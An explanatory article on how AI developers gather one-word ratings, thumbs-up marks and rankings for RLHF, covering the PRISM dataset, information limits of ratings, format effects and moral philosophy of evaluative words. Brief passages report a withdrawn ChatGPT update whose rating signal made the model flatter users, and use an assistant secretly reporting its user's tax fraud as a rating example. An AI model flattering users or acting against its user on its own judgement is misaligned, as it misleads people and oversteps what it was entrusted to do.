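# Collecting the public's value judgements for AI training through one-word ratings

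## One-word ratings and their path into an AI model

A one-word rating is a judgement that a person gives in a single word, or an equivalent mark such as a thumbs-up, with no reason attached. AI developers collect these ratings from their users, from paid workers and sometimes from samples of the general public, and use them to change how a model behaves. Some ratings concern matters that anyone could check, such as whether an assistant got a date right. Others concern values, such as whether an assistant should take sides in politics, when it should refuse a request, or how it should talk about abortion or religion. Questions of value have no list of correct answers to check against, so developers have to rely on people's judgements.

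An *item* is what a person rates. It may be an assistant's reply, a described action, or a statement about how AI should behave. A *rater* is anyone who gives a rating, whether a user, a paid worker, or a member of a public sample.

### Common forms

Public surveys often present a statement, such as "An AI assistant should never tell people how to vote", and offer *agree*, *disagree* and *pass*, where *pass* lets the rater move on without answering. Chat products usually place a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. Researchers studying moral judgement may describe an action, such as an assistant reporting its user's tax fraud to the authorities, and ask whether it is acceptable or unacceptable. Paid raters may get a scale of graded words, such as *excellent*, *good*, *poor* and *reject*. The scale puts items in order but doesn't show how far apart the grades are. A rater may see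 the step from *poor* to *good* as much larger or much smaller than the step from *good* to *excellent*.

### From the word to the trained model

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which of two political parties is better, and it can produce two replies. One argues for a party. The other explains what each party stands for and leaves the choice to the user. A developer shows both replies to 100 people and asks them to mark each one *good* or *bad*.

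The developer converts the 200 words into numbers, usually 1 for *good* and 0 for *bad*, and combines them using an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many ratings into one score, ranking or decision. The simplest rule scores each reply by the share of raters who answered *good*. A stricter rule might require approval from supporters of both parties, and could pick a different reply. Suppose here that the balanced reply wins.

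So far the developer has ratings for only two pieces of text. Users will also ask about referendums, strikes and wars, and nobody can gather 100 ratings for every reply. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings. During training it receives a question and a reply and outputs a number, and the training procedure adjusts it slightly whenever that number differs from the one people gave. After training on many thousands of rated items, it can score replies that no human has seen. It may have learned that people like balance on party politics, but if the balanced replies in the data happened to be longer, it may equally have learned that people like long replies.

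Trainers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This step gives the method its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in its account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew because the model had begun to flatter users. Trainers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The withdrawn update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

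RLHF comes late in a model's training. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this goal differs from the user's. Developers usually reduce the difference first by training the model to imitate good example answers, which doesn't require anyone to define what makes an answer good. RLHF, by contrast, assumes that a numerical score can represent what the user wants and that a machine-learning model can approximate that score from feedback. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, where people judged demonstrated behaviour and the software had no other access to a score.

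*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single mark from users was used to train the model in a working product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The team coded a heart as 1 and no heart as 0, and assembled a million examples, adding extra replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the set. Each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and the 1 or 0. The team used these examples to train a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a heart.

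They then trained the assistant, a much larger model, against three reward models at once, for hearts, helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the procedure generated four candidate replies, picked the one the relevant reward model scored highest and adjusted the assistant towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They then randomly assigned real users to different versions. A version with a small weight on hearts (0.1, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety) received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and a version with a weight of 0.3 on hearts received 28% more.

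Hearts that users leave on one message in a thousand are enough to change how an assistant talks to all users. The ratings are harder to interpret, because a 0 in this dataset can mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it without reacting, or felt something in between. Han and colleagues treat the heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and do not claim to measure satisfaction directly.

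In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score one text by itself, from rankings, which order two or more texts. Developers usually train on rankings. The rater sees two replies and chooses the better one, often on a five-step scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-step scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced the answers to A or B before training. Developers can also convert ratings into comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some newer algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, train directly on approval or disapproval of individual replies. A comparison shows only that the rater judged one reply better than the other, and both may be wrong.

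Ratings can also reach a model through a *constitution*, a list of principles that the developer trains the model to follow. If raters judge statements rather than replies, and enough of them agree that an assistant should stay neutral on party politics, the developer can add that principle to the constitution. AI developers have run public surveys for this purpose.

### Why developers ask for so little

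Part of the answer is that some questions, unlike who the president of the United States is, cannot be settled by looking up a fact. In *The Nature of Preferences*, another chapter of the same textbook, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. Chaudhari and colleagues use humour as their example. A developer who wants a funny model cannot write down a formula for funny, but can ask people whether they laughed. Lambert also says that a core reason the data works so well is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

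One-word ratings are also much cheaper than careful comparisons by professional raters. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as worth roughly half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and larger efforts run into the millions. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user costs the developer almost nothing. It takes a second to give, and a popular product collects millions even if users rate only a tiny share of messages. *Agree* and *disagree* have workable equivalents in most languages, whereas written explanations in thirty languages have to be translated and then read. A word from a fixed list can also be turned into a number without anyone interpreting it by hand.

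Along with the one-word rating, the rater may give the developer the conversation it refers to. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* states that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The developer therefore often has plenty of context for what the rater judged, but no reason for the judgement.

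### The PRISM dataset

Companies keep most of their rating data private, and researchers studying how people rate AI replies have relied heavily on one public collection. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research tasks. Participants came from 75 countries and lived in 38. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The work took place between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Two of the samples, one British and one American, roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

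Participants first filled in a survey that asked them to describe, in their own words, how an AI model should and should not behave. The researchers compare each description to a constitution. Participants most often mentioned factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. They also described their own values and rated statements about what matters in a model, using a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

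Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk with AI models, holding a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, in no more than about 50 words each, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. At the end, participants rated particular qualities of the replies, such as how well written they were, and wrote open-ended comments averaging 29 words.

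A slider between two words captures finer differences than a thumbs up or down. Kirk and colleagues chose it because it records how strongly someone likes a reply, and because scores can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that placing a slider takes more thought than picking a winner, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Unlike in the example of the two political replies, each PRISM participant rated answers in their own conversation, so the same reply was rarely rated by many people.

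Participants' survey answers about what was important in general correlated only weakly with their later slider ratings of qualities in actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the topic, the models or the design of the task may account for this, so the weak correlation does not prove that either set of answers was wrong. But a developer who trained a model on the survey answers would be using a different account of what the same people value than a developer who trained on the slider ratings.

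### Reliability and validity

PRISM links every score to a pseudonymous participant, and some participants happened to score the same reply to the same message more than once. Researchers can therefore check the ratings' *reliability*, the degree to which a rater gives the same answer when rating the same item again. Reliability differs from *validity*, which is the degree to which a rating measures what the developer takes it to measure.

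A rater can be perfectly reliable without giving a valid measurement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. The first person might mark an accurate but cold reply to someone in mourning as *helpful* today and again next month. That rating is stable and reflects a real view, but it doesn't measure whether the reply offered comfort, if that is what the developer wanted to know. Exposing the error takes interviews with raters about how they understood the word, or statistical tests for whether a question works differently in different groups, because asking again will only produce the same answer.

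According to Ghafouri and colleagues, standard RLHF relies on three assumptions: that each rater has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers recovers the true signal where raters disagree. A *preference* here means a disposition to favour one outcome over another consistently across occasions, wordings and choices. These assumptions seem safe when one reply is plainly better written than the other, but they are much less safe for the question about the two parties. A rater might call the partisan reply *bad* because they think assistants should never take sides or because they vote for the other party, and both ratings are recorded as 0.

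A developer who wants to train a model on one-word ratings has to ask what each rater meant by the word and whether different raters' answers can validly be combined. Most technical work has focused on combining them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have to ask what raters meant first, because no method of combining answers can recover preferences that the answers never contained.

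## What a single word can and cannot tell

The format of the question limits how much raters can convey, whatever they mean by a word. Researchers can treat the format as a measuring instrument, calculating its resolution before anyone answers and checking afterwards for errors it introduced.

### The information in one answer

Information theory measures answers in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. *Good* or *bad* therefore carries at most 1 bit, a choice of *agree*, *disagree* or *pass* about 1.6, a five-step scale about 2.3 and a seven-step scale about 2.8. The hundred positions on the PRISM slider allow up to 6.6 bits, but the real figure is lower because people can't place a slider that precisely.

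Answers reach the ceiling only when raters use every option equally often. When they favour one option, the average information per answer, called the entropy, falls. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that fall on option i. Suppose raters mark 90% of replies *good* and 10% *bad*. Then H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1), which is 0.137 + 0.332, or about 0.47 bits. A developer who expects approval learns very little from another *good* (0.15 bits) and much more from a *bad* (3.3 bits), but rarely sees one. Marks in chat products can be more lopsided still. The hearts on Meta's chatbot, at one message in a thousand, work out at roughly 0.011 bits per message, and at 0.47 bits per example in the training set, where the team had raised their share to a tenth.

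Accidental presses further reduce the information in each rating. If a rater thinks half of all replies are good but presses the wrong button one time in ten, each rating carries only 0.53 bits of information about what the rater thought.

Asking more people makes up for much of this. A hundred independent marks on one reply can carry up to 100 bits, enough to roughly estimate the share of people who approve of it. But the raters are all answering the same question, and a developer usually needs answers to others as well.

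### What drops out

When someone rates the reply that argued for one political party, the developer might want to know whether the rater approves of it, whether the rater feels strongly, whether the verdict would change if the user had asked for a partisan argument, and which of four likely reasons explains it. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible positions. Telling them apart takes 5 bits, but a rating of *good* or *bad* provides at most 1.

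Intensity is the easiest to recover of the things a one-word rating leaves out. If 60 people mildly like a reply and 40 find it offensive, it gets 60% favourable ratings, the same as a reply that 60 people love and 40 find a bit dull. A graded scale can show the difference, though adding more steps to it doesn't help with much else.

Opinions about AI behaviour are often conditional. Someone may think that an assistant should keep out of politics unless the user asks for its view. This person agrees with most of the statement "An AI assistant should never give political opinions", but has no accurate one-word rating to choose.

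A single rating also leaves the comparison to the rater. A person who calls an assistant's medical advice *good* may be comparing it with a web search, with their own doctor, or with a worse answer from a minute ago. In a ranking, the rater compares it with the other reply on the screen.

The missing reason matters most when a reward model has to extend the rating to replies that nobody has rated. Two raters may both mark the partisan reply *bad*, one on principle and one out of party loyalty, but they will probably disagree about a reply that argues for the other party. Well-chosen items can therefore recover some reasons from one-word answers, but each further reason takes more items, and the developer has to think of the reason before writing an item to reveal it.

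### Thin and thick words

The choice of word matters as well as the number of options. Philosophers call *good*, *bad*, *right* and *acceptable* thin evaluative words, because they express approval or disapproval but hardly describe the thing being judged. Thick words, such as *rude*, *dishonest*, *kind* and *patronising*, also describe it. Someone who calls a reply *rude* objects to its manner, and someone who calls it *dishonest* thinks it misleads. *Bad* covers both complaints, along with factual errors, clumsy English and unwanted refusals.

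A developer could replace *bad* with a list of thick words and recover part of the rater's reason by adding a few more buttons. But thick words have a verdict built in, so a rater who noticed the moral advice in a reply and welcomed it can't comfortably say whether the reply was *preachy*. Raters who agree on the facts may also pick different words for them, with one calling a reply *blunt* and another calling it *honest*. Thin words avoid these problems and let a developer put a poem and a tax calculation on the same scale, but nobody knows which kind of good the rater had in mind.

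People usually work out from context which kind of good is meant. Language models do this less reliably, as Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* when they tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors, giving 68 sentences. A second set of 68 used the same 17 actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a nurse's wristwatch that might be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

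Two separate groups of native English speakers rated the grammar set from −10 to +10, one for morality and the other for grammar. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" scored about 9 on both. Adding four errors lowered its grammar score to −7 but left its moral score at 8.7. Across the whole set, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05, which means there was almost no linear relation between them.

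It was much higher in many models, including Qwen2.5 7B (0.46), the ten times larger Qwen2.5 72B (0.39), and Gemma 3 27B (0.40). These models' moral ratings matched people's almost exactly, but their grammar ratings rose and fell with the morality of the action. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.8 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. The large closed models in the study didn't do this, but some smaller commercial ones did when the question was about money. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates of economic value, for example, correlated at 0.46 with people's moral ratings of the actions.

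Cho and colleagues also tested whether the moral content was causing the errors. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates descriptions of good deeds from those of bad ones, and reversed the activity along that direction while the model rated something other than morality. Grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and in one case the correlation between a model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55.

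The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary text, where people use *good* for all these things. Models showed the same overlap before any training on human feedback, so RLHF did not create it. Cho and colleagues think RLHF could make it worse by pushing a model to treat different things alike when they earn similar rewards, but they did not test this. The results from human participants are more encouraging for designing rating tasks, because people easily kept the two kinds of good apart when each question named the kind it was about. A button labelled only *good* does not name the kind.

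### What people write when they have room

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked at what raters say when they can use more than one word. They read the 1,500 descriptions of ideal AI behaviour in PRISM, which came from people in 75 countries and averaged about 40 words. One researcher coded every description for the values in it, and a second independently coded a tenth of them.

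Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49% of answers, followed by warmth and friendliness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%). Most of the people who asked for truth wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who wrote more wanted different things. Some wanted to hear all sides so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted authoritative sources, preferably a consensus of experts, and a smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review. Still others wanted the facts, however unpopular, and complained of censorship or political correctness.

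These people would all accept the same reply about the boiling point of water. They would disagree about how an assistant should answer a disputed question, such as whether immigration raises crime, because it cannot both give every worldview equal weight and defer to the experts.

Suppose the same participants had instead rated the statement "An AI assistant should be truthful". Almost everyone would have chosen *agree*. The entropy formula gives 0 bits for an item with unanimous answers, so the developer would have learned almost nothing about how the participants differ. The data would have shown a consensus, even though the participants disagreed about what counts as truth.

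A one-word answer of *agree* or *disagree* would also have lost the conditions that some participants set. One wrote that an assistant "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language except on request. The survey had invited people to describe different behaviour for different contexts, which may have prompted some of these conditions.

On some subjects, one-word answers would have shown how opinion was split but not the reasons for it. About 15% of participants mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Another 11% mentioned guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will discuss or produce, and 65% of them were in favour and 23% against. Answers of *agree* or *disagree* wouldn't have shown that some people with mixed feelings about guardrails had seen a model wrongly flag their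 own fiction, or wanted warnings that they could override, whereas some opponents regarded guardrails as an attack on free speech. A better filter might satisfy people whose fiction had been flagged, but it wouldn't address the free-speech objection.

A list of statements also restricts people to the subjects its writers thought of. When participants answered in their own words, 18% said they didn't want a model to influence their opinions or show bias. A survey without an item on influence would have missed this concern.

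Free text also has problems. Participants wrote what came to mind partway through a survey that took a median of 13 minutes, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Someone also has to interpret the text, and the two human coders reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings therefore depend partly on who coded the answers.

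A check of the facts in 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations found that twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two conversations the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes, and another participant dismissed correct statements about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but a score does not distinguish a rater who valued accuracy from one who missed the errors.

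### When the format changes the verdict

Ratings and rankings do not seem to measure the same thing, since converting one into the other often changes the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small, long-outdated model. Annotators scored individual replies from 1 to 7. In a separate task, annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into rankings, so that a reply with a 5 beat a reply with a 4. Over 500 pairs, the two formats agreed only 40.6% of the time.

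Ties explain most of the mismatch. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Scores were bunched at the top of the scale, with about four-fifths of replies above 4, so many pairs had equal scores even when people could see a difference between the replies side by side. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

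Annotators disagree with each other anyway, so the format is not responsible for all of this. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others, the two matched 62.7% of the time, counting half a match where only one side chose a tie. But annotators' explanations suggest that the format changed what they paid attention to. In one example, those who ranked the replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

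The choice of format also changed which training method seemed to work better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had too few from people. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, and had people compare those replies with ones from a reference model. When people judged by ranking, training on rankings looked about twice as effective, raising the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for training on scores. When people judged by scoring, training on rankings raised it by 4.3 points and training on scores by 5.

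A format can also leave out an answer that many people would have given. The Moral Machine website collected 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people about whom a self-driving car should spare when someone has to die. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, and visitors chose one. Their choices suggested that people want cars to spare the young over the old, women over men and the rich over the poor.

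Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this apparent taste for inequality came from forcing people to choose between two options. When they let participants choose to treat both people equally, many did. Suppose, for example, that 80% of people think age should not count and pick at random when they have to choose, while 20% would always save the younger person. Half of the 80% plus all of the 20% makes 60% for the younger person. This looks like a clear majority for favouring the young, and a sample of millions makes it look more certain.

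*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), by the team behind the Moral Machine, objects that Bigman and Gray used loaded language. "Equally" is an attractive word, and in Bigman and Gray's own second study, which described the option less favourably, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The objection is a good one. The word is also vague, since equal treatment might mean choosing at random, or ignoring age and sex while still saving the larger group. Even after those drops, the lack of an equal-treatment option in the Moral Machine remains a problem for its results, because it asked in whose favour a car should discriminate, and a carmaker first needs to know whether the public wants it to discriminate at all.

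### Ratings of single words

A single-word rating can also mean a rating of the word itself. Psychologists ask many people to rate words in isolation and publish the averages, which they call norms. One large set covers 13,915 English lemmas, or dictionary forms, and records valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is), among other qualities. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reports that 1,827 American online workers supplied the arousal ratings on a scale from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. This reversed the earlier convention, and the researchers later had to flip the published numbers in a correction.

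Raters also have habits. Some give out 9s freely and others rarely leave the middle of the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff separate these habits from real opinions by writing each rating as a sum:

y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ is how far above or below it raters in general place this word, β is the rater's tendency to score high or low, ι is the rater's own view of this word, and ε is noise. The ten raters, all language models, produced 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words. Raters' own views of particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, but only 4.8% for valence. On morality, much of the difference between models came from a general tendency to score high or low.

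Kriegmair and Wulff could separate the parts because every model rated every word several times. Feedback on AI replies, including PRISM's, is rarely collected this way, so a low score may come from either a poor reply or a strict rater.

Best-worst scaling avoids the problem by removing the scale. Raters see four words at a time and choose the most and the least positive. A word's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as most positive, minus the share in which they chose it as least positive. If a word appears 24 times, and raters choose it as most positive 12 times and least positive 3 times, it scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. Raters give no numbers, so a habit of avoiding extreme ones can't affect the scores. The method is also efficient. Each answer is one of 12 possibilities, so it provides up to 3.6 bits of information, and it settles five of the six pairwise comparisons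 among the four words. One set of valence norms used this method to cover nearly 20,000 terms with 1,020 raters. Developers could do the same with four replies to a prompt, but they would learn only how the replies compare, because raters have to choose a best reply even if all four are terrible.

Other researchers have looked for a moral scale in the language models themselves. A model represents a phrase as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, with phrases of similar meaning close together. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues put single verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and fed them to BERT, an early language model. They found the line along which the resulting points spread out most, and argued that it ran from things people should do to things they shouldn't. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like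 Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues compared positions on such a line with people's yes-or-no answers to 117 questions of this kind. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online workers.

Those figures are high, but they depended on the verbs the researchers used to find the line. With random verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. The researchers took their verbs from earlier work that had ranked verbs by their general positive and negative associations. The positive end of that ranking included verbs about celebration and travel, which are pleasant but have little to do with morality.

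Judging words in isolation also removes the circumstances that decide many moral questions. On the 2021 study's scale from −1 (everyone answered no) to 1 (everyone answered yes), the students gave "killing" −0.9 but "killing time" 0.3, and "helping" 0.7 but "helping a thief" −0.7. A strong overall correlation can also hide large errors on single items. The students split evenly on eating meat and most online workers approved of it, but BERT scored it −0.6.

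Pleasantness is a poor substitute for moral approval. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, built a model that uses large collections of books to predict whether people see a concept as morally positive or negative. They compared its predictions with people's ratings of the valence, or pleasantness, of 12,293 words and found a correlation of 0.43, so the two measures share less than a fifth of their variation. Some of the gap will come from the model's own error, since its predictions stand in for human moral ratings. But Xie and colleagues had not expected a perfect match, and they give the example of *dessert*, which people find pleasant without finding it virtuous.

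Asking people directly about morality still gives ambiguous answers unless the question is exact. In one set of norms for 750 nouns, raters reported how closely they relate each word to morality or rules, so *murder* and *honesty* could both score high. A Pew Research Center survey in 40 countries, which Xie and colleagues used to check their model, was more exact. It let people call topics such as abortion "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "not a moral issue". A *good* button under a chatbot's reply has no "not a moral issue" option, and a user who presses it may only have enjoyed the reply.

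## Whether raters report preferences or express attitudes

Suppose an AI assistant finds out that its user is committing tax fraud and reports them to the authorities. A rater reads a description of this and answers *bad*. The rater may mean that they don't want assistants to report people. They may be stating a belief, which could be true or false, that reporting the user was wrong. Or they may only be voicing disapproval, as a crowd does when it boos a referee.

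A rater's preferences can differ from their moral beliefs and from the attitudes they express. Someone who cheats on their taxes might believe that assistants ought to report fraud and still not want their own assistant to do it. Someone else might boo because the assistant sided with the tax office, without considering what they would choose if the decision were theirs.

The developer records a 0 whether the rater is reporting a preference, stating a belief or expressing disapproval, but has reason to treat these answers differently. The developer has to weigh one rater's preference against what other people want. A belief can be mistaken, so the developer can look for a factual error behind it. An expression of disapproval shows how the rater feels, but may not predict what the rater would choose.

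### Emotivism and expressivism

Some philosophers hold that every moral judgement expresses an attitude, as a boo does. A. J. Ayer gave the best-known early version of this view, called emotivism, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that a person who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and expresses disapproval of it, as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" doesn't mention a particular theft, so in his view it states no fact and is neither true nor false.

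Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting one. "I disapprove of stealing" is a report, and it is false if the speaker doesn't mind stealing. A rating of "boo" expresses disapproval, so it can be insincere but not false. A developer can still infer from a sincere "boo" that the rater disapproves of the reply. On Ayer's view, though, the rating gives no information about whether the reply was really bad, because there is no such fact.

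Charles Stevenson, in "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms" (1937) and later work, added that people use moral words to influence each other. He analysed "This is good" roughly as "I approve of this; do so as well". He also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two raters might disagree about reporting tax fraud because one of them believes assistants often mistake honest errors for fraud, and evidence about error rates could settle that. They might also disagree in attitude, wanting opposite things even though they agree on every fact.

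Later philosophers in this tradition, known as expressivists, thought moral judgements had more structure than a boo. R. M. Hare compared them to commands that the speaker is willing to apply to everyone in the same situation. Simon Blackburn described them as stable attitudes that people can criticise and improve, and Allan Gibbard described them as the acceptance of norms about what to do and feel. All of them had to explain why people argue about morality as if moral statements could be true or false, and why those arguments often seem logically valid.

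### The Frege-Geach problem

Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s, building on a point of Gottlob Frege's. Consider this argument:

1. Reporting a user without warning is wrong.
2. If reporting a user without warning is wrong, then getting another assistant to report the user without warning is wrong.
3. So getting another assistant to report the user without warning is wrong.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion, but emotivism has trouble explaining why. A person who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of reporting users, but asserting the second doesn't express this, since someone who is happy for assistants to report users can accept it. If *wrong* gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses, it seems to mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then fail in the same way as "Banks lend money; the river has two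 banks; so the river has two things that lend money."

Blackburn's early reply was that the second premise also expresses an attitude, namely disapproval of condemning the reporting while tolerating the request to another assistant. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes they disapprove of. Critics answered that this person fails to live up to their own standards, which is different from contradicting themselves.

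Gibbard treated each judgement as ruling out some combinations of facts and norms, so that a set of judgements is inconsistent when together they rule out every combination. Critics objected that he needed to explain why forbidding an act is inconsistent with permitting it, but only assumed that it is. Philosophers still disagree about whether any reply to this objection succeeds.

The problem matters for ratings because developers always extend verdicts to cases that nobody has rated. If *bad* states a belief, developers can use logic to extend some verdicts, since a rater who accepts the first two lines above is committed to the third. If *bad* only expresses disapproval, as a boo does, developers can't deduce a verdict on another case without a working account of how attitudes can entail each other.

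A reward model doesn't need such an account, because it predicts ratings from similarities between texts, and a crowd's expressions of disapproval are often predictable. The lack of an account matters more when a developer turns verdicts on particular cases into a principle for a constitution and then assumes that the raters endorse everything the principle implies. Whatever *wrong* means, a one-word rating supplies only the first premise of an inference, which is the verdict on one case. The developer or the reward model supplies the second premise, which links that verdict to other cases, and the rater might have rejected it.

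A rating that expresses an attitude need not be arbitrary, because attitudes can be consistent and can guide what people do. A football supporter may cheer for one team for forty years and refuse to wear a rival's shirt. Expressivists count the link between attitudes and action as an advantage of their theory, because it explains why people who sincerely call something wrong usually try to avoid doing it. An attitude that stays consistent across occasions, wordings and choices meets the definition of a preference used here, even if the person voices it as a boo. A developer can therefore leave the philosophical dispute open and ask whether raters would give the same verdict if it determined an outcome.

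### The low-cost theory of expressive voting

Economists have studied a similar question about elections. They call a vote *expressive* when the voter values casting it, whatever its effect on the result, so the term describes a motive rather than the meaning of moral words. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared this kind of voting to cheering at a match, which shows loyalty but isn't meant to win the game.

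Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed the idea in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Their low-cost theory says that voters trade the pleasure of expression against its expected cost. The value of voting for an option is

p × B + E

where p is the chance that this vote decides the result, B is how much better off the voter would be if the option won, and E is the value of expressing support for it. If the option would make the voter worse off, B is negative.

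Suppose a group votes on a tax that would fund a charity. The tax would reduce one voter's satisfaction by 10 units, but the act of voting for it would add 1 unit. If the vote has a 0.5 chance of deciding the result, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which exceeds 1, so the voter opposes the tax. If the chance is 0.01 and nothing else changes, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is less than 1, so the voter supports it. The voter's choice switches at a chance of 0.1.

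If most members of a large group reason this way, the tax passes even though none of them would have given the money alone. Gordon Tullock called this "the charity of the uncharitable" in 1971. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. At those odds, even a very small E outweighs a large personal stake.

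A moral vote isn't necessarily expressive. Some people want the charity to have the money and would vote for the tax at any value of p. Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016), in *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, include this in their model of a left-wing voter who would earn more under an unequal distribution of income. The voter chooses the equal distribution when

d ≥ p(x − δ)

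Here x is the money the voter would gain from inequality, δ is the value they place on an equal outcome, and d is the value they place on voting for equality. With x = 12, δ = 2 and d = 1, the net stake is 10, and the voter again switches at p = 0.1. If δ were 12 or more, the voter would choose equality however likely the vote was to count. So to detect expression, an experimenter has to change p and see whether the vote changes.

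### Experiments on expressive voting

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni ran a voting experiment in 2009 with 104 participants in groups of 4 to 24. As Tyran and Wagner describe the design, the vote was between two ways of distributing money. Option A was fairer and produced a larger total. Option B paid more to the people who were allowed to vote and less to the others. Voting for either option cost a small amount, and abstaining was free. The experimenters then picked one eligible voter at random and carried out that person's choice for the whole group. By changing the number of eligible voters, they varied each voter's chance of deciding the outcome from 9% to 100%.

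The results supported the low-cost theory. Voters were more likely to choose the fair option when their vote was less likely to count, but most still chose the option that paid them more.

Shayo and Harel found a weaker effect in 2012 with 360 participants, who voted in groups of six on how to divide $50. Among those with money at stake, 29% chose an equal split when their vote had a 24% chance of deciding the outcome, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. Each group also included two observers with no money at stake, and 75% to 100% of them chose the equal split whatever the odds.

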